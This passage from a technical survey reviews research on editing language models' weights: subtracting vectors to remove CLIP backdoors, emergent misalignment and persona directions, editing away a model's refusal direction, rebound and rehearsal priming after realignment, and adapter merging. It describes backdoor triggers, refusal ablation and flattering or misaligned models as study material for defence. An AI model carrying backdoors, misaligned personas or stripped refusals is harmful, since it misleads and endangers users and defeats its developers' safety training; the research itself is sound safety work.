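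Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, tested subtraction on CLIP. They trained a backdoored model a little further on 2,000 images containing the trigger, then subtracted a scaled version of the resulting weight change from the backdoored model. The arithmetic is the same as in a reversal, but the aim is removal, because earlier training had installed the backdoor. The new weight change stood in for the backdoor's part of the earlier one, which nobody had recorded separately.

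Before the subtraction, the attack worked on 91 to 100 per cent of triggered images across three datasets and three kinds of trigger. Afterwards it worked on fewer than 2 per cent, and the models kept about 96 per cent of their accuracy on clean images. Abdelraheem and colleagues also report a low disentanglement error between the clean and triggered behaviour. Part of this finding repeats the subtraction result, because they define the clean vector as what remains after subtracting the trigger vector. The part about triggered images is new because it tests whether the trigger vector alone can reproduce the backdoor in the original model.

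These results depend on knowing the trigger. When Abdelraheem and colleagues had to reconstruct it from the model's behaviour, the attack still succeeded 15 per cent of the time in one test on a larger CLIP model. The reconstruction tool could not find the trigger for BadCLIP, a more sophisticated attack. A vector taken from a model trained on other data usually worked, but in the worst case accuracy on clean inputs fell from 74.8 to 62.9 per cent.

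Pawlak and colleagues proposed a defence that requires no knowledge of the attack. The defender plants a simple backdoor, such as one triggered by a white square, in their own model. The difference between that model and a clean one gives a generic backdoor vector, which the defender subtracts from the suspect model. The method relies on different backdoors having similar vectors.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, tested the defence on image models built by merging six fine-tuned models, one of them backdoored. When the attacker had used full fine-tuning, the generic vector reduced the attack's success only from 98.4 to 64.2 per cent. When the attacker had used LoRA, success fell from 86.1 to 8.6 per cent. In both settings average accuracy on clean images fell by about 20 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues were promoting their own defence, which trains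 a corrective vector on images instead of using a ready-made one. It reduced the attack's success to 0.5 and 3.8 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by about 4 to 5 points. The generic vector therefore did more damage than removing the backdoor required, because it was a poor match for the backdoor.

An installed persona or a habit of flattery has no trigger, so a developer trying to subtract one is at a disadvantage compared with a defender who knows the trigger. The developer can easily train a substitute, but has no separate set of inputs on which the trait should be absent.

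### Robot skills: suppression without containment

Most studies of subtraction test labels or short text. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, tested whole sequences of actions. Their models control a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. One model could perform ten household tasks, such as opening a drawer. For each task, they also had an expert version that had learned only that task, through a LoRA adapter. They subtracted each expert's weight change from the ten-task model and tested the result on all ten tasks.

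At full strength, subtraction almost eliminated the target skill in five of the ten tasks, and the other skills survived to some degree. It did not remove the target skill in three tasks, and in two of these the model still succeeded every time. In the last two tasks, it eliminated the target skill but also ruined the other nine. Increasing the strength to 1.5 eliminated every skill, whichever one was the target.

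Wang and colleagues then adjusted the strength for each of the five successful cases and tested them again from new starting positions. The target skills stayed at zero successes in 20 attempts, so all five cases would have counted as complete successes if only the target skill had been tested. But the other skills kept an average of 52 per cent of their original success rate, ranging from 78 per cent in the best case to 4 per cent in the worst. In four of the five cases, at least one unrelated skill fell to zero.

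Removing several skills at once worked even worse. When two vectors were subtracted together at reduced strength, the robot succeeded at the skills it was meant to keep 10 per cent of the time. With three or more, it could do nothing. Subtracting the vectors one after another didn't help, and neither did adjusting them to point in unrelated directions.

Nearly orthogonal task vectors do not guarantee that subtracting one will leave other skills intact. Liu and colleagues prove that if a model uses separate features for separate tasks, certain weight vectors will be orthogonal (have a cosine similarity of zero), and they designed a training method that encourages this. However, orthogonality does not imply that the features are separate. Wang and colleagues found that the task vectors in all four of their sets of robot tasks were almost orthogonal, with average similarities of about 0.013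 to 0.014. Yet after subtraction, success on the skills that were not targets averaged 62 per cent in one set and 6 per cent in another. Subtraction did the most damage in the sets whose tasks share movements or intermediate goals, and Wang and colleagues consider this overlap a possible explanation.

The experiments also show that adding τ and subtracting it do not always have opposite effects. Subtracting the drawer vector from the ten-task model reduced its success rate at opening drawers from near-perfect to zero. Adding the same vector, which had come from a drawer-opening expert, also lowered the success rate, to 50 per cent.

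The subtraction also failed the relearning test described earlier. After 250 steps of new training, the edited model opened the drawer in 85 per cent of attempts, while a model that had never learned the skill still failed every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the subtraction probably masked the skill instead of erasing it, though they tested this for only one skill.

All of these results come from simulation, and most from a single training run. A robot may also be an especially severe test, because each small error changes the next camera image. Long conversations are similar, because a model's earlier replies become part of its later input.

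### Emergent misalignment, where a narrow habit becomes a general trait

Emergent misalignment is almost the opposite of a backdoor, because the training data cover one subject, such as medical advice, but the resulting trait also appears in conversations about money, politics or the future of AI. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) measured how training changed a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The changes on prompts like those in the training data overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated prompts, so there is no separate set of inputs to which a subtraction could be confined.

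*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) suggests that misalignment spreads because becoming generally misaligned fits the training data better, and is more stable, than learning only to give bad medical advice. A model can learn the narrow behavior alone, but Soligo and colleagues achieved this only by adding a penalty based on KL divergence to the training. In principle, a developer would want to subtract the difference between the general and narrow versions, but a developer who has already trained the narrow version can use that instead.

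The smallest adapters show most clearly what such training changes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that emergent misalignment appears even with a single rank-1 adapter. In such an adapter, A is a single row and B a single column. The adapter multiplies the input by A to get one number, then adds the fixed direction B, scaled by that number, to the layer's output. A therefore roughly determines when the adapter acts, and B determines what it does.

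In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned to give bad medical advice through nine rank-1 adapters, the narrow habit and the general trait were partly separate. Two of the adapters were associated with misaligned answers about medicine, and six others with misaligned answers on other subjects. Strengthening different groups of adapters supported this division. But the division was rough, so removing the six might not leave a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. Classifiers that used the adapters' activity to tell the different kinds of answer apart were right only 60 to 69 per cent of the time.

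The same line of work shows why the trait is hard to find in the weights. Researchers can estimate a direction for misalignment by averaging a model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracting the average over aligned ones. In a model with one rank-1 adapter, this direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the adapter's B, though steering the model along either one made it misaligned. Removing the direction from B reduced misalignment by 30 per cent, while removing it from the activations at the same layer reduced it by 76 per cent. An edit to the weights can therefore leave in place much of a trait that an edit to the activations would remove.

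If every misaligned model used the same direction, one vector could correct them all, but the evidence that they do is mixed. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen models, a direction taken from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced misalignment in another, trained on dangerous sports advice, from 20.2 to 4.5 per cent. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports a different result for a 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction from its activations reduced misaligned answers from about 21 to 10 per cent, but removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not help.

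Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions from four kinds of training data and found that they overlapped only partly. After they corrected for patterns common to all activations, the similarity was 0.27 for code and medicine and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other five pairs. Drake and Eberstadt describe the misaligned persona as a group of related directions with a shared component. If they are right, subtracting one version of the trait may leave others in place.

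The percentages in this field also need careful interpretation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that using a different judge or threshold to score the same answers can substantially change the measured rate. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment was sensitive to minor features of the training data, and that an apparently instant cure through further training was largely an effect of response length. Comparisons within a single experiment are safer. In Drake and Eberstadt's test, removing a random direction left the rate at about 22 per cent, so the fall to 10 per cent was not simply due to disturbing the model.

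A smaller adapter can produce a broader trait. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-weight model on insecure code, a rank-1 adapter made 10.4 per cent of its answers to general questions misaligned, a rank-64 adapter 1.3 per cent, and full fine-tuning almost none. They suggest that a small adapter doesn't have the capacity to learn the narrow coding habit in isolation, so training uses a misaligned persona that the model already contains. The pattern did not appear in 7- and 14-billion-weight models, and with bad medical advice both LoRA and full fine-tuning produced misalignment in more than a fifth of answers. Still, an adapter that changes few directions in the weights can change a great deal of behaviour, so its low rank is no evidence that subtracting it would have only narrow effects.

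Drake and Eberstadt also tried to stop the trait from forming by steering the activations away from the misaligned persona while they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 per cent in the 32-billion-weight model and from about 24 to 50 per cent in a 7-billion-weight one. They should have fallen if the trait were simply movement along the persona's direction. Steering in random directions did not raise the rate, and the result held across three training runs at each size.

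Training may compensate for the steering. The data still reward bad advice, so training strengthens the weights' push towards the persona to overcome the steering, and the extra push remains when the steering stops. This is consistent with an existing preventive method, which steers models towards the unwanted trait during training so that the weights need to change less to produce it. Drake and Eberstadt emphasise the type of data instead. With insecure code, the persona was a shortcut that the model did not need, and keeping the weight updates away from the persona's direction did reduce misalignment. With openly harmful medical advice, they argue, the persona was one part of a solution spread more widely through the model, so blocking one direction did not block the trait.

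## Training a trait away, and what remains afterwards

To subtract a trait, a developer needs a weight vector that captures it. To train a trait away, the developer needs only examples of the behaviour that should replace it. For a model that flatters its users, these might be a few thousand candid comments on poems, business plans and computer programs, and training continues until the flattery stops showing up in tests. Call the base model's weights θ₀ and the change that installed the trait τ₁. The corrective training adds a change of its own, τ₂, so the result is

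θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂

τ₂ need not cancel τ₁, because training reduces the model's errors on the corrective examples but does not penalize distance from θ₀. A model has billions of weights, so a vast number of settings fit a few thousand examples equally well. Training usually stops at a setting close to its starting point, which is the model with the trait.

A model can return to its original test score and still behave differently than it did before. Suppose a model refuses 30 per cent of harmful requests and opens its refusals in ten different ways, all equally common. A developer trains it on refusals that always open with "Sorry" until it refuses nearly everything, then trains it back to 30 per cent. Half of its refusals may now open with "Sorry".

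### Behaviour can recover while a weight edit stays in place

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* describes an experiment on five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. The researchers found the direction in each model's activations associated with refusing, then edited the weights to weaken or remove it. The average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 90 to 6 per cent. They then fine-tuned the edited models on a general collection of instructions and answers, in which only about one example in a thousand was a refusal. The average refusal rate rose to 61 per cent, and one model, SOLAR-10.7B, returned to its original rate.

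To find out whether training had undone the edit, they computed a recovery ratio for the edited direction, d:

ρ = (‖dᵀW(fine-tuned)‖ − ‖dᵀW(edited)‖) / (‖dᵀW(original)‖ − ‖dᵀW(edited)‖)

W is an edited weight matrix, and ‖dᵀW‖ measures how strongly that matrix writes along d. A ratio of 1 means the direction is back at its original strength, and 0 means it is still as weak as the edit left it. The 20 runs also covered a second edit, which shortened the models' answers, and a second kind of training. Across all of them, the ratio averaged 0.004 (0.4%) and never exceeded 0.02 (2%). Even in the runs where refusals came back, it averaged only 0.010.

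Fine-tuning changed the weights along the edited direction, d, 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but the pattern of those changes hardly resembled the pattern that the edit had removed (cosine similarity 0.071). The models apparently learned to refuse through a different mechanism. The researchers did not find that mechanism and could not tell whether it reused existing parts of the network or was new.

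The behaviour seems to have recovered more when the training pushed harder against the edit. When the researchers instead used reinforcement learning with a reward that only occasionally favoured refusal, the refusal rate stayed at 7 per cent. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the comparison doesn't show that one method is less likely to undo the edit.

In these experiments the edit removed a habit and training restored it, which is the reverse of training away an unwanted trait. Corrective training could plausibly suppress flattery in the same way, leaving most of τ₁ in the weights. This is a guess, because τ₁ comes from training and is more complicated than an edit to one direction. The experiments also used full fine-tuning. The researchers expect low-rank adapters to disturb such an edit even less, since adapters have less freedom to change the weights, but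 they did not test this.

### Realigning a model with a second adapter

The closest test with adapters comes from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They built twelve narrow sets of bad examples by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each prompt had both a harmful answer and a good one. The procedure was as follows:

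1. Train an adapter on 4,100 harmful answers from one of the twelve sets.
2. Fold it into the base model.
3. Attach a fresh adapter and train it on 4,100 good answers, from the same set or a different one.
4. Measure emergent misalignment on 240 broader prompts covering 29 subjects.

In tests of every pairing of harmful and good training sets on three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, most pairings brought misalignment down to nearly zero, even when the good answers came from a different subject and task than the harmful ones. A developer who wants to train this trait away may therefore not need to know which data installed it. Misalignment had spread more selectively than the correction did. A model trained on harmful tutoring, for example, misbehaved mostly when tutoring or giving advice.

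Askin and colleagues give exact rates for a related method, distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that another (the teacher) assigns to each possible next token. The teacher was the original base model, and the student was a model with a misaligned adapter merged into it. The student again learned through a fresh adapter.

| Student | Misaligned answers before | After distillation on ordinary prompts | After distillation on the harmful examples |
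|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.3% | 0.4% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The most surprising result is in the last column, where the misalignment almost vanished even though the student was trained on the same harmful text that had misaligned it. This time, the student learned to match the probabilities that its teacher, the base model, assigned to that text, and those probabilities mattered more than the text itself.

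These results are excellent on the first test of a clean removal, whether the trait disappears, but they leave the other tests open. On a similar but not identical mix of prompts, the unmodified Llama model gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time. The treated model's rate of 0.4 per cent may therefore mean that it has become more cautious than the unmodified model. Askin and colleagues also did not test how quickly the misalignment would return under new harmful training.

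The design also ensures that the harmful adapter's change remains, because it was folded into weights that stayed frozen while the second adapter learned. Anyone who detaches the second adapter gets the misaligned model back in full. Folding in the second adapter as well prevents this, but leaves both changes in the weights. Distillation from the base model requires having that model, and anyone who has it could simply use it instead. Distillation therefore makes sense mainly when the altered model has also gained a skill worth keeping, but matching the base model's outputs may remove that skill too.

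The effect of response length mentioned earlier can also make realignment results misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* trained adapters on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and prevent the second round of risky advice from misaligning it, the opposite of quick relearning. Once the researchers matched the safe answers to the risky ones in length, they could misalign the model again. Experiments on how fast a trait leaves or returns therefore need good and bad examples that differ only in the trait.

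### Rebound and rehearsal priming

Huang and colleagues ran the most direct test of what remains after a trait has been trained away. In each experiment, they installed a behaviour, trained the model in the opposite direction until the behaviour returned to its starting level, and then exposed the model to the original training data again.

| Behaviour | Data for installing and re-exposing | Data for reversing | Score |
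|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe replies to harmful prompts | Unsafe replies | Share of replies judged safe |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmful or incorrect advice | Correct advice | Share of answers judged misaligned |
| Sentiment | Positive film reviews | Negative film reviews | Share of continuations judged positive |

Huang and colleagues also ran the sentiment experiment the other way round, starting with negative reviews. Every stage used 8,192 examples. They chose versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B that had gone through pre-training (the initial training on a huge body of text) but not the usual instruction and safety training, so that earlier safety training would not affect the results. They first gave each model some general training in following instructions. They left Qwen3-8B out of the safety experiment because its pre-trained release already includes some safety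 training.

In the reversal stage, the score fell back to its starting level within a small number of steps, whether the installation had been short or long. This happened with both harmful and desirable behaviour. A misaligned model, for example, improved rapidly once it was trained on correct advice. Huang and colleagues call this tendency to return "rebound".

If one model still behaved slightly more safely than another after the reversal, it would reach a high safety score sooner in the third stage. To rule out this head start, the researchers checked the reversed models every 128 training steps, then at every step near the target, and picked the version whose score was closest to the starting level. For safety and sentiment, the gap had to be below 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. For misalignment, where they had only 44 test prompts, they allowed 0.03.

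From these matched starting points, the behaviour returned faster in models where the first stage had lasted longer. Huang and colleagues call this effect rehearsal priming, and they found it in every setting and model they tested, with three training runs for each. The most worrying case is emergent misalignment, where a few steps of harmful training brought back the broad misbehaviour after training on correct advice had removed it.

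The reversed models must therefore retain some trace of the first stage. To look for it, Huang and colleagues measured the probability that the reversed versions of Gemma-2-2B assigned to the original training data. The figures below are average log-probabilities per token (a word or part of one) from the first of three runs. Values closer to zero mean that the text is more probable.

| Steps in the first stage | 0 (untreated model) | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
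|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | −1.376 | −1.152 | −1.103 | −1.064 | −1.041 |
| Positive reviews | −3.000 | −2.893 | −2.885 | −2.881 | −2.874 |
| Negative reviews | −3.038 | −2.921 | −2.915 | −2.910 | −2.903 |
| Misalignment | −2.318 | −2.080 | −2.111 | −1.925 | −2.131 |

No reversed model returned fully to the untreated value. In the safety experiment, each token of the safe replies was still about 25 per cent more probable than in the untreated model after 128 steps of installation, and about 40 per cent after 1,024 steps. Yet all these models gave safe replies equally often. For safety and sentiment, the value rose steadily with the length of installation in all three runs. The misalignment figures are noisier, and in this run the longest installation left a smaller rise than the shortest.

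Part of the rise may have nothing to do with the trait. Every model except the untreated one in the first column had gone through both stages of training. In the sentiment experiment, most of the rise had appeared by 128 steps. Training on negative reviews also teaches a model about film reviews in general, which would make positive reviews more probable too. Testing a model that had received only the reversal training would show how much of the rise this explains, but none was included. The differences between the 128-step and 1,024-step models are better evidence, because all of those models saw both kinds of data.

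### The two forces

Huang and colleagues explain both findings with a formula for how a small training step changes the score. In its simplest form, which treats a reply as a single word, it is

ΔS ∝ S(1 − S) × [(a − b)·p − S Σa² + (1 − S) Σb²]

S is the share of replies that show the behaviour. The list a gives the probability of each word among replies that show the behaviour, b gives the same for replies that do not, and p gives the probabilities in the training data.

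The term (a − b)·p is the driving force. It is large when the training data consist of words the model already uses whenever it shows the behaviour. The other two terms make up the rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state. The sum Σa² measures how narrow the behaviour is. It equals 1 if the model always uses the same word and 0.1 if it uses ten words equally often.

The refusal example shows how priming works. In the untreated model, S is 0.3 and refusals have ten equally common opening words. Suppose compliant replies also have ten equally common openings. Training on refusals that open with "Sorry" then gives a driving force of 0.1 and a rebound force of −0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.04, or 0.14 in total. After installation and reversal, S is 0.3 again, but "Sorry" opens half of the refusals and the other nine words split the rest equally. The driving force is now 0.5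 and the rebound force about −0.01, or 0.49 in total. The refusal rate therefore starts to rise about three and a half times as fast as in the untreated model, although both start at 30 per cent.

The formula also predicts that narrow behaviour is fragile. If a model that refuses 90 per cent of the time is trained on data unrelated to refusing, the driving force is close to zero. The rebound force then pulls the refusal rate down, and it is eleven times as strong with a single fixed opening (−0.89) as with ten equally common openings (−0.08).

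Huang and colleagues tested this prediction by training models to refuse, using four sets of replies. One repeated a single sentence, one drew on ten stock sentences, one used ordinary refusals written by another model, and one contained those refusals rewritten in ten styles, from poetic to technical. The more varied sets produced safer models, and that safety lasted longer under both harmful training and training on ordinary instruction data. Someone training flattery away would therefore do better with many kinds of candid answers than with one stock phrase of criticism.

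Huang and colleagues acknowledge limits to their theory. They could not measure the two forces in a real language model, so their experiments check only whether behaviour changes as the formula predicts. The derivation assumes that learning one text affects another in roughly the same way throughout training, which is more plausible when fine-tuning is short. The derivation covers training on example replies but not reinforcement learning.

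All of these experiments used full fine-tuning. An adapter may leave a smaller imprint because it has fewer parameters to train, or a larger one because it relies more on general features of the model. Nobody has compared the two methods under matched conditions. If a developer trains a trait into an adapter and then out of the same adapter, without changing the base weights, detaching the adapter removes any imprint.

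### Elasticity: a pull towards pre-training

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already reported the rebound, with a different explanation. It treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so training on several collections of text amounts to compressing them together with limited capacity. Pre-training uses an enormous collection, and training for safety or style uses a tiny one. Further training on a little new data then worsens the model's fit mainly on the tiny collection, where a worse fit adds least to the total compressed size.

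Ji and colleagues' theorem states that a model's loss of fit to each dataset is inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If the pre-training data are 1,000 times as large as the safety data, a small disturbance harms the fit to the safety data roughly 1,000 times as much. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. They call the property elasticity and divide it into resistance to leaving the pre-trained state and rebound towards it.

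One study tested resistance by saving three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then training earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier outputs gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. Some margins were wide, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and others were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

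To test rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies or positive reviews, and then on up to 2,000 unsafe replies or negative reviews. Models that had seen more safe or positive examples started with higher scores for that behaviour, but their scores fell faster in the second stage, levelling off as the models approached their pre-trained behaviour. The initial fall was also steeper in models with more pre-training and in larger models, which were compared at three sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

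The two accounts agree that behaviour added by a small amount of fine-tuning is easy to reverse, which helps anyone removing an unwanted trait but is a problem for anyone relying on a safety adapter. They differ on the cause. In the elasticity account, the model reverts towards its pre-trained state because of the large amount of pre-training data. In the simplified formula of Huang and colleagues, the rebound depends on the model's current replies, and no term represents the pre-trained model.

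The two accounts also differ on what a reversed model should look like. Elasticity, a pull towards the pre-trained state, explains why the behaviour returns but does not by itself explain why models with identical scores should differ according to their training history. The elasticity theorem treats all the data as if the model had learned them together, so it does not account for the order of training. Huang and colleagues measured log-probability partly because it is closely related to compression, and even on that measure the reversed models had not fully returned to their earlier state. They regard their finding as adding to elasticity rather than refuting it. Both could be right if a general pull restores the overall behaviour while the details of the replies keep some trace of earlier training.

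### Several rounds of installing and reversing

*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of misalignment and realignment. Over the rounds, misalignment training produced less and less unsafe models and realignment training produced less and less safe ones, until the scores settled. The model therefore did not swing more easily between the two behaviours, as it might have if each exposure had primed the next. Its general usefulness also declined modestly. One version of the experiment used the same dataset for both directions, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. This realigned the model better than other data did, but the two processes still did not mirror each other.

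This doesn't contradict rehearsal priming, which concerns how fast a behaviour returns in one further exposure, not how strong it eventually becomes. It shows that training with the good and bad labels swapped doesn't reverse the earlier changes to the weights. A developer who repeatedly trains a model back and forth to correct it may end up with a slightly less capable model that blends both behaviours.

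*The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports a smaller example of path dependence in preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A setting called β controls how strongly this training keeps the model close to its starting point. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 scored +0.29 on a measure of logic, while models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 scored −0.12. The evidence is weak because there were only five runs of each kind, and one of two significance tests fell just short of the usual threshold. The second group also trained for twice as many steps, so the extra training could have lowered its score, rather than the earlier stage at a higher β.

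### Earlier behaviour and earlier representations

A fine-tuned model can also retain the ability to process an earlier version's internal activations, a property Sharma and Trivedi (2026) named in *Representational Inertia*. They ran a fine-tuned model and its precursor on the same input and gave the fine-tuned model the precursor's activations partway through. The remaining fine-tuned layers usually still produced fluent text, but the model largely behaved like its precursor. The intervention weakened trained safety behaviour in most of the models tested, and it suppressed emergent misalignment and backdoors when the activations came from a clean model.

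The result suggests that fine-tuning often changes what the early and middle layers pass on, while the later layers can still act on the old signals. It is weaker evidence that a trait survives inside the treated model, because the returning behaviour may come from the precursor. Sharma and Trivedi make this point about models trained to forget hazardous knowledge. They also found a direction, computed from the treated model alone, that recovered part of the lost performance, so some of the knowledge had remained. If a flattering model is trained to be candid, the precursor is the original flattering model, so anyone who has it already has the full trait.

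### Whether quick relearning is a defect

Quick relearning is plausibly a general feature of how models learn. Huang and colleagues relate their finding to older theory about linear models, in which training on a new task alters only the parts of the old solution that affect the new task. The rest stays as it was and can speed up later learning. The effect also appeared with safe replies and cheerful film reviews, so it isn't specific to bad traits, and it helps developers who want to restore lost safety training.

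A short relearning time is also meaningful only when compared with the time the untouched base model takes to learn the trait, because a few steps of training on harmful advice can misalign some models that have never seen such advice. If a treated model becomes misaligned after 20 steps and the base model after 22, the removal has left almost nothing of the trait behind.

When a trait is installed through an adapter, the base model provides a point of comparison. If a corrected model relearns the trait much faster than the base model learns it, the correction has left a residue. That residue could still be harmful even if every other learning process leaves one too. Huang and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which small amounts of loosely related, benign data brought back knowledge that models had been trained to forget. If dispositions behave the same way, someone doing routine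 fine-tuning could bring back a trait they never wanted and didn't know the model once had.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Comparing the edited model with the untouched base model counts any familiarity with the subject as residue, including what the corrective examples taught. It is fairer to compare it with a model that received the corrective training but never had the trait, because this counts only the effect of the trait itself. The robot experiment described earlier came close to this by measuring how fast the edited model relearned to open a drawer, compared with a model that had never learned the skill. Nobody has yet published the fairer comparison for dispositions trained into a language model through an adapter and then trained out.

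## Adding several trait adapters together

Corrective training adds a weight change meant to oppose an earlier one, but developers can also add weight changes that are meant to coexist. For example, a developer with separate adapters for formality, cheerfulness and candour might add them together to get a single model with all three traits. Researchers call this composition.

Composition succeeds if each trait appears at the strength the developer chose and nothing else about the model changes. Suppose the formality adapter alone, at half strength, raises a model's score on a formality test from 2 to 3. After the developer adds the cheerfulness adapter, the formality score should still be 3, the model should be as cheerful as the second adapter alone would make it, and its arithmetic should be as good as before. Interference is any failure to meet these conditions. Weight disentanglement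 can't be the standard because these traits all affect the same replies.

### Why the models need a common base

Averaging the weights of two models sounds likely to produce nonsense. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why it often doesn't. Fine-tuning usually moves a model only a short way, so two models fine-tuned from the same base tend to stay in the same low region of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For the average of two such models, θ_avg, Song and Zheng give the bound

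loss(θ_avg) − ½[loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance between the two models cuts the worst-case penalty to a quarter. Models trained separately from scratch are much further apart. They may also hold the same feature in differently numbered internal units, in which case averaging mixes unrelated features.

The bound is too weak to guarantee that traits compose. If θ₁ has learned to be cheerful and θ₂ hasn't, an average that is only halfway between them in cheerfulness still satisfies the bound.

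### Averaging the products or the factors

A LoRA adapter's weight change is the product BA (leaving out the constant α/r), so there are two ways to average two adapters. One is to compute each product first and average the results:

½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂

The other is to average the two B matrices and the two A matrices separately, then multiply:

½(B₁ + B₂) × ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms are cross terms, the same kind that subtracting factors produces. A 2 × 2 weight matrix with two rank-1 adapters illustrates the effect of these cross terms. Let B₁ and A₁ both be (1, 0), and B₂ and A₂ both be (0, 1), with each B written as a column and each A as a row.

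| Method | First row of the merged change | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Average the products | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Average the factors | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The first adapter reads the first number of the input and changes the first number of the output, and the second adapter does the same with the second number. The input (1, 0) should therefore involve only the first adapter. Averaging the products changes the output by (0.5, 0), half of what the first adapter would do alone. Averaging the factors changes it by (0.25, 0.25), which cuts the first adapter's effect to a quarter and also produces the second adapter's output.

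*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for averaging two adapters' factors, A and B, separately. With weights λ and 1 − λ, this scales the adapters' own products by λ² and (1 − λ)² and adds cross terms, which combine one adapter's A with the other's B, scaled by λ(1 − λ). The result equals the weighted average of the adapters' products if one of the weights is zero, or if the adapters have the same A or the same B.

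Averaging the factors also makes the result depend on how they happen to be stored. Flipping the signs of both B and A leaves an adapter's effect unchanged, but averaging the adapter's factors with those of its flipped copy gives zero.

Averaging factors keeps the merged adapter at the original rank and size, whereas the exact sum of two rank-16 adapters can need rank 32. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, used this method to personalise models. They trained one adapter for each quality a user might value in a text, then estimated the merging weights from the user's choices between pairs of outputs. For radiology summaries they had 29 adapters, so an equal-weight average of the factors contains 29 × 29 = 841 products, only 29 of which pair factors from the same adapter. Even so, after 100 choices per simulated user, the personalised merge won 91.7 per cent of decided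 comparisons with the equal-weight one.

Averaging factors can therefore give useful control. The comparison does not show that each quality appeared at its chosen strength, and Shen and colleagues warn that the merged model may not match the trade-off a user wants, even when that preference is estimated accurately. For a rival method that uses negative weights, they merged the exact products instead. Averaging factors squares each adapter's weight, which would lose the minus sign.

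### How task arithmetic, TIES and DARE choose what to keep

After computing each adapter's weight changes, a developer can combine them most simply with task arithmetic, which scales the changes and adds them up without discarding any. If three adapters change the same weight by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.3, and the scale is 0.5, the weight moves by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

TIES tries to prevent adapters from cancelling one another. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, describe its steps:

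1. Trim each adapter's weight change by keeping only its largest entries and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, choose the dominant sign, the one with the larger total among the changes that survived.
3. Average only the changes that have that sign.

If all three changes in the example survive trimming, the positive ones add up to 1.0 and outweigh the −0.3. TIES therefore discards the −0.3 and averages the other two, giving +0.5.

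DARE, short for "drop and rescale", thins out each adapter at random:

1. Set each entry of the weight change to zero with probability p.
2. Divide the entries that remain by 1 − p, so that the expected change stays the same.
3. Combine the thinned changes by task arithmetic or TIES.

With p = 0.5, the +0.6 becomes either 0 or 1.2. When two adapters change the same weight, both changes remain only a quarter of the time, so they overlap less often.

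All three methods use only the size and sign of the weight changes, without testing how those changes affect the model's behavior. In TIES, an adapter with large weight changes tends to determine the signs in the merged result, even if the developer cares more about a trait carried by an adapter with smaller changes. DARE assumes that a trait is spread so redundantly across the weights that dropping a random half of the changes does little harm.

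### Personality vectors

The closest test of combining dispositions is *Personality Vector*, which used the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for the high end and one for the low end of each trait, on 10,000 example dialogues each. They subtracted the original weights from each copy to get ten personality vectors. Because these vectors came from whole fine-tuned models rather than adapters, the researchers did not have to choose between adding products and adding factors.

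To measure personality, they turned the 44 items of a standard questionnaire into interview questions and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated at 0.92 with those of human raters. The original model scored 2.80 on extraversion, the high-extraversion copy 4.48 and the low-extraversion copy 1.95.

The researchers added each trait vector on its own at 20 strengths from 0.1 to 2.0, and the correlation between strength and trait score was above 0.9. Agreeableness scores could range from 1.1 to 4.9. Strengths above 1 made a trait stronger than it was in the fine-tuned copy, and the model still followed instructions about as well as before.

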